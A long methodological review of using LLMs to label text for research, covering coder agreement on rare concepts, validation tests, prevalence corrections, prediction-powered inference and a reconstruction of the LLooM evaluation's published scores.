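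The same thing happens with real coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 random texts per study. All three, who were PhD students in political science, coded every text without discussing any. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of labels. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it depends on prevalence.

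The published figures also show how often the coders split. Three coders giving yes/no labels either all agree on a text or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs matches. A pairwise agreement of 90.0% therefore means that the coders split on 15 of the 100 texts. Combined with that agreement, alpha gives the approximate share of yes labels, which limits how many texts all three coders can have marked yes.

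| Concept | Pairwise agreement | Alpha | Yes labels | Split texts | Texts all three marked yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial issues in diplomats' interviews | 90.0% | 0.37 | 9% | 15 | 3 at most |
| Western dysfunction in state-media videos | 88.7% | 0.39 | 10% | 17 | 4 at most |
| Fiscal policy in World Bank loan conditions | 88.0% | 0.73 | 34% | 18 | 22 to 28 |
| Negative campaigning in a laboratory election | 98.7% | 0.87 | 5% | 2 | about 4 |

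Raw agreement is about the same in the first three rows. But the coders agreed on more than 20 positives for fiscal policy, while for commercial issues they agreed on at most three of the 15 to 18 texts that at least one coder marked positive. Rare concepts don't always produce this much disagreement. Negative campaigning, in the last row, was the rarest of the four, and the coders hardly disagreed about it, because an attack on an opponent is easy to recognise in a message of 140 characters.

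Alpha itself is unstable with so few positives. If two more negative-campaigning texts had each received a yes from only one coder, alpha would have fallen from 0.87 to about 0.76.

### Thirteen LLMs, three coders and 165 crowd workers

Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 LLMs, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), the codebooks they had used themselves. Alpha between the human coders ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, so the researchers compared the seven studies with an alpha above 0.4 with the seven below it.

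| | Alpha above 0.4 | Alpha below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha between human coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between LLM and coder, all models except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| LLM matches one coder when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| LLM matches one coder when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among LLMs when coders are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among LLMs when coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

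The last two rows use 2p(1 − p) to measure disagreement among the LLMs, where p is the share of the 13 that answer yes. The value is 0 when they all agree, 0.26 when two dissent, and about 0.5 when they split 7 to 6. In the table, the LLMs agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and they disagreed among themselves mostly on the texts that also split the coders.

Crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts where the LLMs disagreed. Each of the 165 workers coded 20 texts from one study, half of them texts on which the LLMs agreed most and half on which they agreed least. Disagreement among workers was 0.24 on the first half and 0.38 on the second. Alpha with the three coders averaged 0.20 for the workers and 0.33 for the LLMs, and the LLMs had the higher alpha in 11 of the 14 studies. For "Western dysfunction", the workers' alpha was much higher than the LLMs'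 (0.43 against 0.22).

Experts also disagreed more often on texts where the LLMs disagreed. Five political scientists who specialise in the subjects each coded 20 texts on climate security or fiscal policy. They agreed with one another 93% of the time where the LLMs agreed, and 60% of the time where the LLMs disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues also tried three datasets that have detailed codebooks by the original researchers. On sentences from British party manifestos, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of about 0.44 with the six original coders, whose alpha among themselves was 0.45.

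They conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts and coding rules, and that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer an attentive person to a capable LLM. The first claim is well supported, but the second goes further than the evidence when concepts are rare, for three reasons.

The coders had no pilot round and no chance to settle difficult cases. This kept the comparison fair, but Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the human benchmark probably understates what a trained team would achieve. Also, when a concept is rare, the texts on which people agree are nearly all negatives. An LLM that answered no to every interview text would match the coders on at least 82 of the 85 texts where they all agreed about commercial issues. An LLM could score the 81% in the table and still miss many clear positives, and a sample of 100 texts with three clear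 positives is too small to show whether it does.

The third reason is that a difficult text isn't necessarily ambiguous. People and LLMs may all struggle with a text even when a careful reading of the codebook gives one answer.

### What a clearer codebook changes

One way to separate the two is to improve the rules and see whether the disagreement goes away. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with Cold War memoranda, where coders judged whether each text was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics and resolve or about military matters. Alpha between the coders was 0.27 with the first codebook. The revised codebook added fuller definitions, worked examples of both kinds of text, and guidance for memoranda that mix the two. Alpha rose to 0.64, which closed about half the gap to perfect agreement.

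The human coders' agreement may have improved partly through familiarity, since the same three people recoded the same 100 texts and one of them had written the new rules. But most of the recent LLMs also agreed better with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Crowd workers, randomly assigned to one of the two codebooks, disagreed less under the revised one (0.29 against 0.42). Their agreement with the three coders rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions, so a revision that helps people and most recent LLMs can still make a small model less accurate.

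### Plausible labels for the wrong concept

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith assume that each document has one correct label when the codebook is fully specified, an assumption that Nakamura and colleagues reject. Under this assumption, every error is either a conceptualization error, meaning the codebook leaves something out, or an operationalization error, meaning somebody misapplied it. Halterman and Keith leave truly ambiguous tasks aside.

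They worry about incomplete codebooks. A human coder would ask about the gaps, but an LLM can, in the words of the published abstract, "silently accept an underspecified concept" and return labels that look fine. They list studies that used such codebooks, including their own earlier study of police inaction during communal violence in India, which asked a model whether police had failed to "intervene" without defining the word.

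Labellers can all agree and still be using the wrong definition for the project. Thirteen LLMs that have learned the everyday meaning of "protest" may all label a report of smashed shop windows as protest, even though the researcher's theory concerns only peaceful protest. Checking for disagreement among the LLMs would not flag the document, and untrained coders working from the same sparse codebook might also say yes. *Codebook LLMs* notes that one dataset on electoral contention counts resignations and complaints by elites as protests, while the CAMEO event scheme excludes them.

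Halterman and Keith simulated a study in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent ones lowered it sharply. When the codebook excluded violent protests, a standard correction based on 1,000 human labels removed the bias caused by errors in 10,000 LLM labels. When the codebook didn't mention violence, the estimate stayed biased no matter how accurate the LLM was, because the human labels didn't separate peaceful protests from violent ones either.

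They propose two checks on a codebook. Experts in the field should agree that it covers every relevant aspect, and two experts working from the text alone should agree almost perfectly. The first check matters more for the problem they describe, since two experts can agree because they share an unwritten assumption.

LLMs can also fall short where the rules are clear and people agree. In Goodall and colleagues' ritual data, two coders had an F1 of 0.95 with each other on singing in unison, while the best LLM reached 0.78. Such a gap should be attributed to the model rather than to ambiguity.

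### Human agreement as the benchmark

The simplest way to allow for disagreement is to compare the LLM's agreement with a coder to the agreement between two coders. In the worked example at 5% prevalence, a second coder gets an F1 of 0.64 against the first, so an LLM with the same score does as well as the second coder, even though 0.64 would look poor on its own. The perfect LLM gets 0.79 against the first coder.

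This comparison assumes that the coders are accurate enough to be worth matching, which is often false for rare concepts. At 1% prevalence the two coders' F1 is 0.30, and an LLM that matched it could be as inaccurate as a coder whose yes labels are wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The benchmark is also hard to estimate, because at that prevalence each coder labels only about 29 of 1,000 sampled documents yes.

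The result can depend on who the coders are. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students classified evaluative language in TED talks, and an experienced linguist labelled 440 of the sentences. The students agreed poorly with one another, while the LLMs matched the linguist best, with an F1 of up to 0.77 after fine-tuning. The students' agreement would have been an easy benchmark to beat, and their labels would have been a noisy reference. The linguist's labels are probably a better reference, but we can't estimate how often one person errs from that person's labels alone.

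### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an LLM can replace human coders. The test needs at least three coders and 50 to 100 documents.

1. Leave out one coder. For each document, work out how well the LLM's label agrees with the remaining coders' labels, and how well the left-out coder's label does.
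2. Compute the share of documents on which the LLM does at least as well as the coder, and the share on which the coder does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the coder's lead is smaller than a margin ε, which allows for the lower cost of the LLM. The suggested margins are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat for every coder, correcting for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

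Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. At least one LLM passed on eight of the datasets, and none passed on the other two.

A serious weakness of the test is that an LLM can pass it without ever finding a rare concept. Suppose an LLM answers no to everything and is judged against three coders with the error rates above at 5% prevalence. It can differ from the left-out coder only on the 6.4% of documents that this coder marked yes, so the coder's lead can never exceed 6.4 points. The smallest suggested margin is 10 points. Because ties count for both sides and some of the coder's yes labels are mistakes, the expected lead is only about 1.8 points, and the LLM would pass comfortably with 100 documents.

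Calderon and colleagues found something close to this in their data. When experts rated the consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, they chose 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral's ratings were similarly lopsided, and it scored far above the other LLMs, which chose 5 only about 30% of the time. Yet Mistral's ratings barely correlated with the experts' over the whole dataset (0.12). Calderon and colleagues think the high score captures a nuance that correlation misses, but they also propose reweighting the documents when labels are imbalanced. For a rare yes-or-no concept, an adjustment like this is essential, and the result then depends on the few positives in the sample, about five in 100 documents.

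The test also measures conformity, since Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, the best possible judge always returns the coders' majority vote, even when that vote is wrong. A successor, *AltRA-Test* (2026), measures whether the members of a panel of people and an LLM agree with one another about as well as those of an all-human panel, and it works when different coders label different documents. According to the paper, the result should be reported alongside the level of human agreement, because passing means little when that agreement is very low. The paper also warns that the test can't detect errors the LLM shares with the coders.

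### Majority votes

With three coders, the usual reference label is the one that at least two of them chose. If their mistakes are independent, coders who each have a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 produce majority labels with a recall of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.999. Using these labels instead of a single coder's raises a perfect LLM's apparent F1 from 0.79 to 0.97 at 5% prevalence and from 0.46 to 0.93 at 1%.

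The assumption that coders err independently is a strong one. If half of each coder's false alarms at 1% prevalence come from the same near misses, which a vague rule leads everyone to mark yes, voting can't remove those shared errors and the apparent F1 is 0.65 instead of 0.93. Voting also doesn't help with concepts that are easy to overlook. Individual coders missed about half the positives for Goodall and colleagues' six features, and a majority of three such coders would still miss about half. Having each coder reread the documents that only one of them marked yes would recover more positives than a third vote.

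In the political science replications, LLMs' alpha was on average 0.08 higher with the majority label than with single coders. Nakamura and colleagues caution that the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more accurate, since a majority vote can overrule a defensible minority reading.

### Splitting error into ambiguity and model error

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to estimate how much of an LLM's error nobody could avoid. After settling the reference labels, they have two new people label a small sample from the instructions that the LLM received. If h is the share of texts on which these people depart from the reference and m is the share on which the LLM does, then

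error due to the task = h × m / (h + m)

error due to the model = m − h × m / (h + m)

Xu and colleagues applied this method to four education datasets with ordered categories, such as grammar ratings, and computed results separately for answers one step from the reference and answers further away. Yes-or-no labels don't allow this split because there is only one kind of wrong answer. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all the improvement was in the model's part of the error, while the task's part changed by less than a percentage point. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method isolates ambiguity.

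The formula would produce much the same pattern whatever the cause of the errors. If people err on 20% of texts and an LLM's error rate falls from 50% to 40%, the part attributed to the task falls from 14.3% to 13.3% and the part attributed to the model falls from 35.7% to 26.7%. The arithmetic alone therefore assigns nine-tenths of the improvement to the model. The formula also ignores whether the people and the LLM were wrong about the same texts, which would suggest a shared difficulty.

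Xu and colleagues say that their method depends on a trustworthy reference, and they used samples with equal numbers from every category. If the reference is a single fallible coder and the concept has 5% prevalence, a perfect LLM disagrees with the reference on 2.4% of documents and a second coder disagrees on 4.6%. The formula then attributes about a third of the LLM's apparent errors to the model, although the LLM made none. Overall error rates also combine misses with false alarms, so a researcher studying a rare concept would have to estimate h and m separately for documents the reference labels positive. A random sample of 40 documents contains two or three of these.

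### Leaving contested documents open

Nakamura and colleagues suggest not choosing a single label when more than one is defensible. Instead, they put bounds on the share of documents that express the concept, counting every contested document as a no for the lower bound and as a yes for the upper bound. Researchers judge which documents are contested in a random subset. For the remaining documents, they use disagreement among LLMs as a proxy for that judgement and correct its errors using the subset.

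These bounds hold only if the labels on the uncontested documents are right, and they are wide when positives are few. If all three coders agreed that three of the interview texts were about commercial issues, and the 15 texts they split on count as contested, the concept's prevalence is between 3% and 18%.

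## Counts and regressions built on LLM labels

Researchers usually go on to count how many documents express a concept, rank concepts by those counts, or include the labels in a regression. The LLM's errors carry over into these results, and labeling more documents doesn't average them out, because the LLM tends to make the same kinds of error throughout.

### A ranking of security incidents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a Top 10 of risks in LLM applications and ranks them mainly by a vote among practitioners. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared that vote with public incident reports. They collected 7,714 reports from vulnerability databases and a database of AI controversies. Three LLMs assigned each report to one of 20 risk categories or marked it out of scope, which produced usable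 labels for 6,639 reports.

Precision was estimated from 323 classifications checked by hand, and recall from 1,200 incidents adjudicated by one reviewer. Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the LLM reads. It was 31% for the exposure of hidden context, because attackers often expose that context to write a better injection, and reports of the two look alike. It was 13% for attacks on the databases of numerical text representations that many LLM applications search.

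A category's true count is the number of flags times precision, divided by recall. Suppose recall is 0.80 for two categories. One has 400 flags at 13% precision, which gives an estimated 65 true incidents. The other has 100 flags at 93% precision, which gives 116. The second category has nearly twice as many true incidents despite having a quarter as many flags.

Correcting the counts fixes this only if the precision estimates are good, and 323 checks spread over 20 categories come to about 16 each. If 2 of 15 checked labels are right, the 95% interval for precision runs from 4% to 38%, and the 400 flags could stand for anything from 19 to 189 true incidents. Lambros and Wilson carry this uncertainty into the ranking with a Bayesian model, and most categories end up with a 90% interval that spans ten or more of the 20 ranks. (They also write that low-precision categories get large upward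 corrections. Low precision on its own calls for a downward correction, and only missed incidents push a count up.)

The correction is weakest for the 342 reports of AI controversies. Nobody checked precision there, and for 16 of the 20 categories nobody measured recall either, so the model starts by assuming a precision of about 50% and a recall of about 1%. Applied directly, those assumptions would turn ten flagged reports into about 500 true ones, more than the 342 reports in that part of the corpus.

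The reference labels may also be biased toward the LLMs' labels. The reviewer first labelled each incident without seeing the LLMs' votes and disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. After seeing the votes, the reviewer overrode the consensus on only 553 of the 1,200 incidents, or 46%. The reviewer therefore seems to have switched to the LLMs' label on about 350 incidents. Some of those changes probably corrected the reviewer's own mistakes, but others may have copied the LLMs' mistakes into the reference labels.

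The incident ranking agreed only weakly with the practitioners' vote (weighted kappa 0.20, interval −0.16 to 0.57). Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but twelfth by incidents, while misinformation ranked thirteenth in the vote but second by incidents. Lambros and Wilson give the incident data a quarter of the weight in their combined ranking, which seems sensible given how uncertain the measurements are.

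### Rare signals in conversation logs

Chatbot developers use the same method on their users' conversations. Privacy limits how many of those conversations people can read, so there is little published evidence about errors.

Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reviews a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper of the same title. The researchers had LLMs sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages by topic and purpose. They published most of their prompts and tested the classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with another service. The human labellers agreed only moderately on the topics of those conversations (a kappa of 0.46) and very little on whether the user seemed satisfied (0.13).

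A sample of 149 messages can support a claim about a common topic such as writing, but not about a rare one. The paper classified 1.9% of messages as relationships and personal reflection, so a sample of 149 would include about three of them. If the classifier caught every true case and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages, about half of that 1.9% would be false positives, and the sample could easily fail to show this.

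OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers much rarer signals.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI published no precision or recall for these classifiers. It warned that the estimates might change materially. In a footnote, it explained that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, as when testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

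If the raw share of flagged messages is 0.01%, the false alarm rate can't be above about 0.01%, so specificity must be at least about 99.99%. Precision could still be anywhere from near 0 to 1, because a false alarm rate of 0.005% would make half of the flags wrong. Hand-checking 100 flagged messages would estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. Recall would be much harder to estimate, since the missed messages are scattered among billions of others.

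According to Thoughtful Technologist's review, users sent about 26 messages a week each in mid-2025. If the flags for psychosis or mania fell on messages at random, about 0.26% of users would receive one in a given week, nearly four times the reported 0.07%. Flagged users must therefore have averaged about four flagged messages each. This makes random classifier errors a less likely explanation, but the classifier could also repeatedly flag a novelist writing about a delusional character.

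An earlier study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), used 25 LLM classifiers to detect cues such as loneliness and dependence. Its researchers expected occasional misclassification and presented the results as descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of individual conversations. This is reasonable for common cues, but for rare ones false alarms usually outnumber misses, which makes the total count too high.

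Anthropic published more about its errors. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small LLM screened out irrelevant conversations, then Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It rated 0.076% of all conversations as severe for distorted beliefs.

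On the validation set, more than 95% of the ratings fell within one step of the human rating. The scale has only four steps, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one step on every conversation except the severe ones. A more informative result is that the screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe sign, so the whole procedure's recall can't be much above 0.90.

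Screening can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the first LLM passes 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives, and the second has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on the texts that pass. If their errors are independent, together they have a recall of 0.72 and a false alarm rate of 0.25%. At 1% prevalence, precision would be 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the second LLM alone. Two LLMs from the same developer probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

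Sharma and colleagues also found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, with an interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, but it covers only sampling error. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, false alarms would account for a fifth of the 0.048%, and the true figure would be well outside the interval. Sharma and colleagues consider 0.048% a likely lower bound, since many users who regret following the chatbot's advice never return to mention it. Whether it is a lower bound depends on how many of the detected cases are false alarms.

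### Correcting a count

When researchers know a classifier's recall and false alarm rate, they can work back from the flagged share to the true prevalence. The classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 5.75% of documents when the prevalence is 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

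Here it gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct. The result depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false alarm rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 2.3% |
| 0.80 | 6% | −0.3% |
| 0.70 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 5% | 0.9% |

An error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate more than doubles the estimate or makes it negative, while an error of ten points in recall barely changes it. Nearly all flagged items are false alarms, so the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers.

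A researcher would need about 84,000 human-labelled negatives to measure the false alarm rate precisely enough to estimate a prevalence of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points. Labelling about 9,900 random documents and counting the positives would give the same margin without an LLM. The Rogan-Gladen correction therefore makes sense for a rare concept mainly when a large validation set already exists and its documents resemble the collection closely enough for the error rates to apply.

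### Regressions

A regression can give wrong results even if the LLM's overall error rate is low, because the errors may differ between groups. Suppose 10% of the articles in each of two newspapers express a concept, and the LLM finds 80% of those in both. It wrongly flags 5% of the other articles in the first newspaper and 8% in the second, whose style is closer to the concept. It then flags 12.5% of all articles in the first and 15.2% in the second. With 5,000 articles from each, this difference is highly significant, and adding articles would make it more so, although the true difference is zero and the LLM is more than 90% accurate on both.

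Errors that are the same in both groups shrink a true difference to J times its size, so the study may miss it. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often either problem changes a conclusion. They replicated 37 annotation tasks from published social science, using 18 LLMs and several prompts to produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

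Conclusions drawn from the LLM labels were wrong for about 31% of the hypotheses with the best models and for half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. Even when the LLM labels correctly showed a significant effect, its estimated size was often wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some model configurations.

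In an analysis of what predicted wrong conclusions, the strongest predictor was how close the result from the human labels was to the significance threshold. Near a p-value of 0.05, almost 70% of the conclusions were wrong. The characteristics of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variance, the model's performance on the task for 8%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1%. Agreement between human coders didn't predict the risk.

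This last finding also affects how to read the 31%. A result that barely passes the threshold with one set of human labels might well fail with another, so some of the errors that Baumann and colleagues attribute to LLMs would also appear if a second team of people recoded the texts. This doesn't explain the risk of error for strong effects, but it makes the average depend on how many borderline hypotheses the study included.

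Researchers can also exploit this flexibility. By choosing among the tested models and a few paraphrased prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. They could also hide 98.1% of the true effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%. Readers who see only the final model and prompt can't tell whether this happened.

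### Combining a few human labels with many LLM labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to correct the LLM's errors in the final estimate. For a count, the researcher has the LLM label the whole collection and people label a random sample, and then calculates:

prevalence = share the LLM flags in the collection + average of (human label − LLM label) in the sample

In the 1% example, the LLM flags 5.75% of the collection. In the sample, people say yes to about 1% and the LLM to about 5.75%, so the average difference (human minus LLM) is about −4.75 points. Adding that to 5.75% gives an estimate of about 1%. This method doesn't require knowing the LLM's recall or specificity, and the estimate is right on average however bad the LLM is.

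In a regression, each document gets an adjusted outcome. It equals the LLM's label if nobody checked the document. If somebody did, it equals

LLM label + (human label − LLM label) / π

where π is the document's chance of being in the human sample. Suppose π is one in ten, and the LLM says yes to a document that the coder marks no. The adjusted outcome is 1 − 10 = −9, which offsets the nine similar false alarms that nobody checked. A related method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), uses the same formula but first trains a small model on the human sample to predict the human label from the LLM's label and the other variables in the regression.

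These methods remove the bias, but they can add chance error. The table gives the standard error of the estimated prevalence, in percentage points, for the same classifier as before and 1,000 random human labels. The collection is large enough that its own sampling error is negligible.

| Prevalence | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI with a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.26 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
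| 5% | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

At 20% prevalence, PPI cuts the error by almost a third. At 1%, it more than doubles the error, because the LLM's many false alarms add noise. The last column shows the error when the researcher multiplies the LLM's labels by the weight between 0 and 1 that makes the error smallest. At 1%, that weight is 0.14, so the LLM's labels have little effect on the estimate. Sampling by the LLM's label helps more for a concept this rare. Drawing half of the 1,000 documents from those the LLM flagged would lower the error to 0.21.

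Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, combine a tuned weight with targeted human labelling. They ask the LLM for a label and then for its confidence, and have people label more of the documents on which the LLM is likely to be wrong. Across datasets on politeness, climate stance and political bias, this reduced the number of human labels needed by more than a quarter. In a regression of politeness on hedging words, the method's effective sample size was 30% larger than the number of human labels, while that of plain PPI with a random sample was 17% smaller. Treating the LLM's labels as human labels gave 90% intervals that contained the right value only 52% of the time.

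Baumann and colleagues tested DSL and this confidence-based method among 21 ways to reduce wrong conclusions. Both brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. I expect much of that increase from any valid method, because an interval based on only a few hundred human labels is wide, and many real effects are too small to detect with it. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and LLM labels. With 1,000 human labels alone, about 20% of the conclusions were still wrong.

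Researchers also have to choose whether to keep the LLM's probabilities or only its labels. A label alone doesn't distinguish a yes with a probability of 0.55 from one with 0.98. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for a probability for each category. They compared probabilities with labels on news sentences, online comments and protest events, using 300 to 500 human judgments and 2,000 random draws of the human sample.

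Using the LLM's probabilities instead of plain labels lowered the error of the corrected regression coefficients in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 21% with PPI and by 1% to 4% with DSL. DSL with probabilities also had lower error than the human labels alone in all nine. If error falls with the square root of the number of labels, matching DSL's error with human labels alone would take 18% to 61% more of them. PPI with plain labels had slightly higher error than the human labels alone for all three models on the protest events and the online comments, as the arithmetic above suggests can happen.

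On the protest events, however, regressions on the uncorrected LLM output had lower errors (3.4 to 4.1 points) than every corrected version (4.1 to 5.4), because the LLMs' bias was smaller than the random error the correction added. A researcher would need many human labels to know this in advance. Uncorrected output did worse on the news sentences, where Qwen's probabilities had an error of 16.8 points, compared with 12.35 for the human labels alone.

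All of these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, objects that human coders get tired and apply rules inconsistently, and that a third or more of crowd workers may use LLMs themselves. She proposes accepting a label if texts that an LLM writes from the label alone are similar enough to the original, provided that the LLM can also recover labels from its own texts and that different labels produce clearly different texts. This may work for the sentiment of a headline, but it is a poor fit for a rare concept that occupies one sentence of a long document, because a text written from that label would resemble the original very little. The test also doesn't estimate recall or specificity, so researchers can't use it to correct a count.

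## Reporting variation between datasets and between concepts

Correcting a count for labelling errors requires the error rates for that concept, but papers usually publish averages over many concepts. A researcher can't tell from an average whether the LLM handles the concept they need, or how common the tested concepts were. The LLooM evaluation, for example, reported a mean accuracy of 0.91 and a mean F1 of 0.59. The paper gives just enough other numbers to estimate the missing information roughly.

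### The LLooM evaluation

Lam and colleagues tested LLooM's labelling step, which ran on GPT-3.5, on four collections: political social media posts, toxic online comments, abstracts from UIST (a user interface conference), and social impact statements from papers for NeurIPS (an AI conference). They ranked LLooM's concepts in each collection by the share of documents the LLM had flagged and picked one concept at random from each quarter of the ranking. The 16 concepts were chosen to cover a wide range of prevalence, so their average doesn't describe a typical LLooM concept.

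The plan was to draw 50 flagged and 50 unflagged documents for each concept, with extra unflagged documents to reach 100 if the LLM had flagged fewer than 50. Two members of the research team labelled the 400 political posts, and one person labelled the other three sets. Only "Strongly agree" counted as a yes. The table gives the published means, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | F1 | Precision | Accuracy |
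|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statements | 0.55 (0.14) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.90 (0.02) |
| Political posts | 0.68 (0.10) | 0.95 (0.01) | 0.90 (0.02) |
| Toxic comments | 0.61 (0.18) | 0.65 (0.27) | 0.91 (0.02) |
| UIST abstracts | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.59 (0.25) | 0.92 (0.04) |

Across all 16 concepts, mean precision was 0.70 and mean recall was 0.59. On the political posts, Cohen's kappa was 0.64 between the two human annotators, and 0.63 and 0.645 between LLooM and each annotator. Lam and colleagues conclude that LLooM labels about as well as another human annotator.

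The separate kappas for the four political concepts support a more qualified conclusion. On "Advocacy", LLooM agreed with the two people better (0.74 and 0.78) than they agreed with each other (0.60). On "Social Justice Focus" it agreed with them worse (0.46 and 0.53, against 0.64). The averages come out nearly equal because these differences cancel. (The four human kappas average 0.62, slightly below the 0.64 in the text.)

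### Recovering the missing counts

The table of results leaves out recall, prevalence and the counts behind the scores. Recall follows from the other two scores:

recall = F1 × precision / (2 × precision − F1)

For the political posts, recall is 0.68 × 0.95 / (1.90 − 0.68) = 0.53, so LLooM missed almost half of the positives. An accuracy of 0.90 means 10 errors per 100 documents, and an F1 of 0.68 with 10 errors requires about 10.6 true positives. At a precision of 0.95, about 0.6 of the 10 errors are false positives and the other 9.4 are misses, so about 20 documents in 100 are positive.

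| Dataset | Implied recall | Implied positives per 100 | Implied LLM flags per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statements | 0.50 | 12 | 10 |
| Political posts | 0.53 | 20 | 11 |
| Toxic comments | 0.57 | 12 | 11 |
| UIST abstracts | 0.48 | 9 | 8 |

These figures are approximate because the formulas hold for a single concept and the inputs are averages over four. The implied recalls average 0.52, while the paper's figure is 0.59, which shows roughly how large the error can be. The row for political posts should be the most reliable, since precision and accuracy varied least there.

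Even so, the published scores don't fit a sample in which the LLM had flagged half the documents. With 50 flags, a precision of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, F1 would be 0.90 and kappa 0.80, far above the published 0.68 and 0.63. Lam and colleagues also justify using Cohen's kappa partly by describing their data as "approximately balanced", which doesn't fit 20% positives. Perhaps the LLM had flagged far fewer than 50 documents for most concepts, or the scored documents differed from the planned sample.

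The kappas allow a more detailed reconstruction for the political posts. The counts below reproduce all four published kappas between LLooM and the first annotator, the mean accuracy of 0.90, and the mean precision of 0.95. Their mean F1 is 0.69, compared with the published 0.68. Other counts would fit too, so the table only illustrates what the original data could have looked like.

| Concept | TP | FP | FN | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
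|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 21 | 1 | 9 | 69 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Event | 15 | 1 | 9 | 75 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Political Party Positions | 11 | 1 | 9 | 79 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Social Justice Focus | 5 | 0 | 10 | 85 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

One published number, the 0.01 for precision, doesn't fit these rows, where the standard deviation is about 0.03. With so few flags, a single false alarm changes a concept's precision by 4 to 20 points, so four concepts would rarely have precisions within a point or two of each other. The figures in brackets may therefore be something other than the spread over four concepts of 100 documents each.

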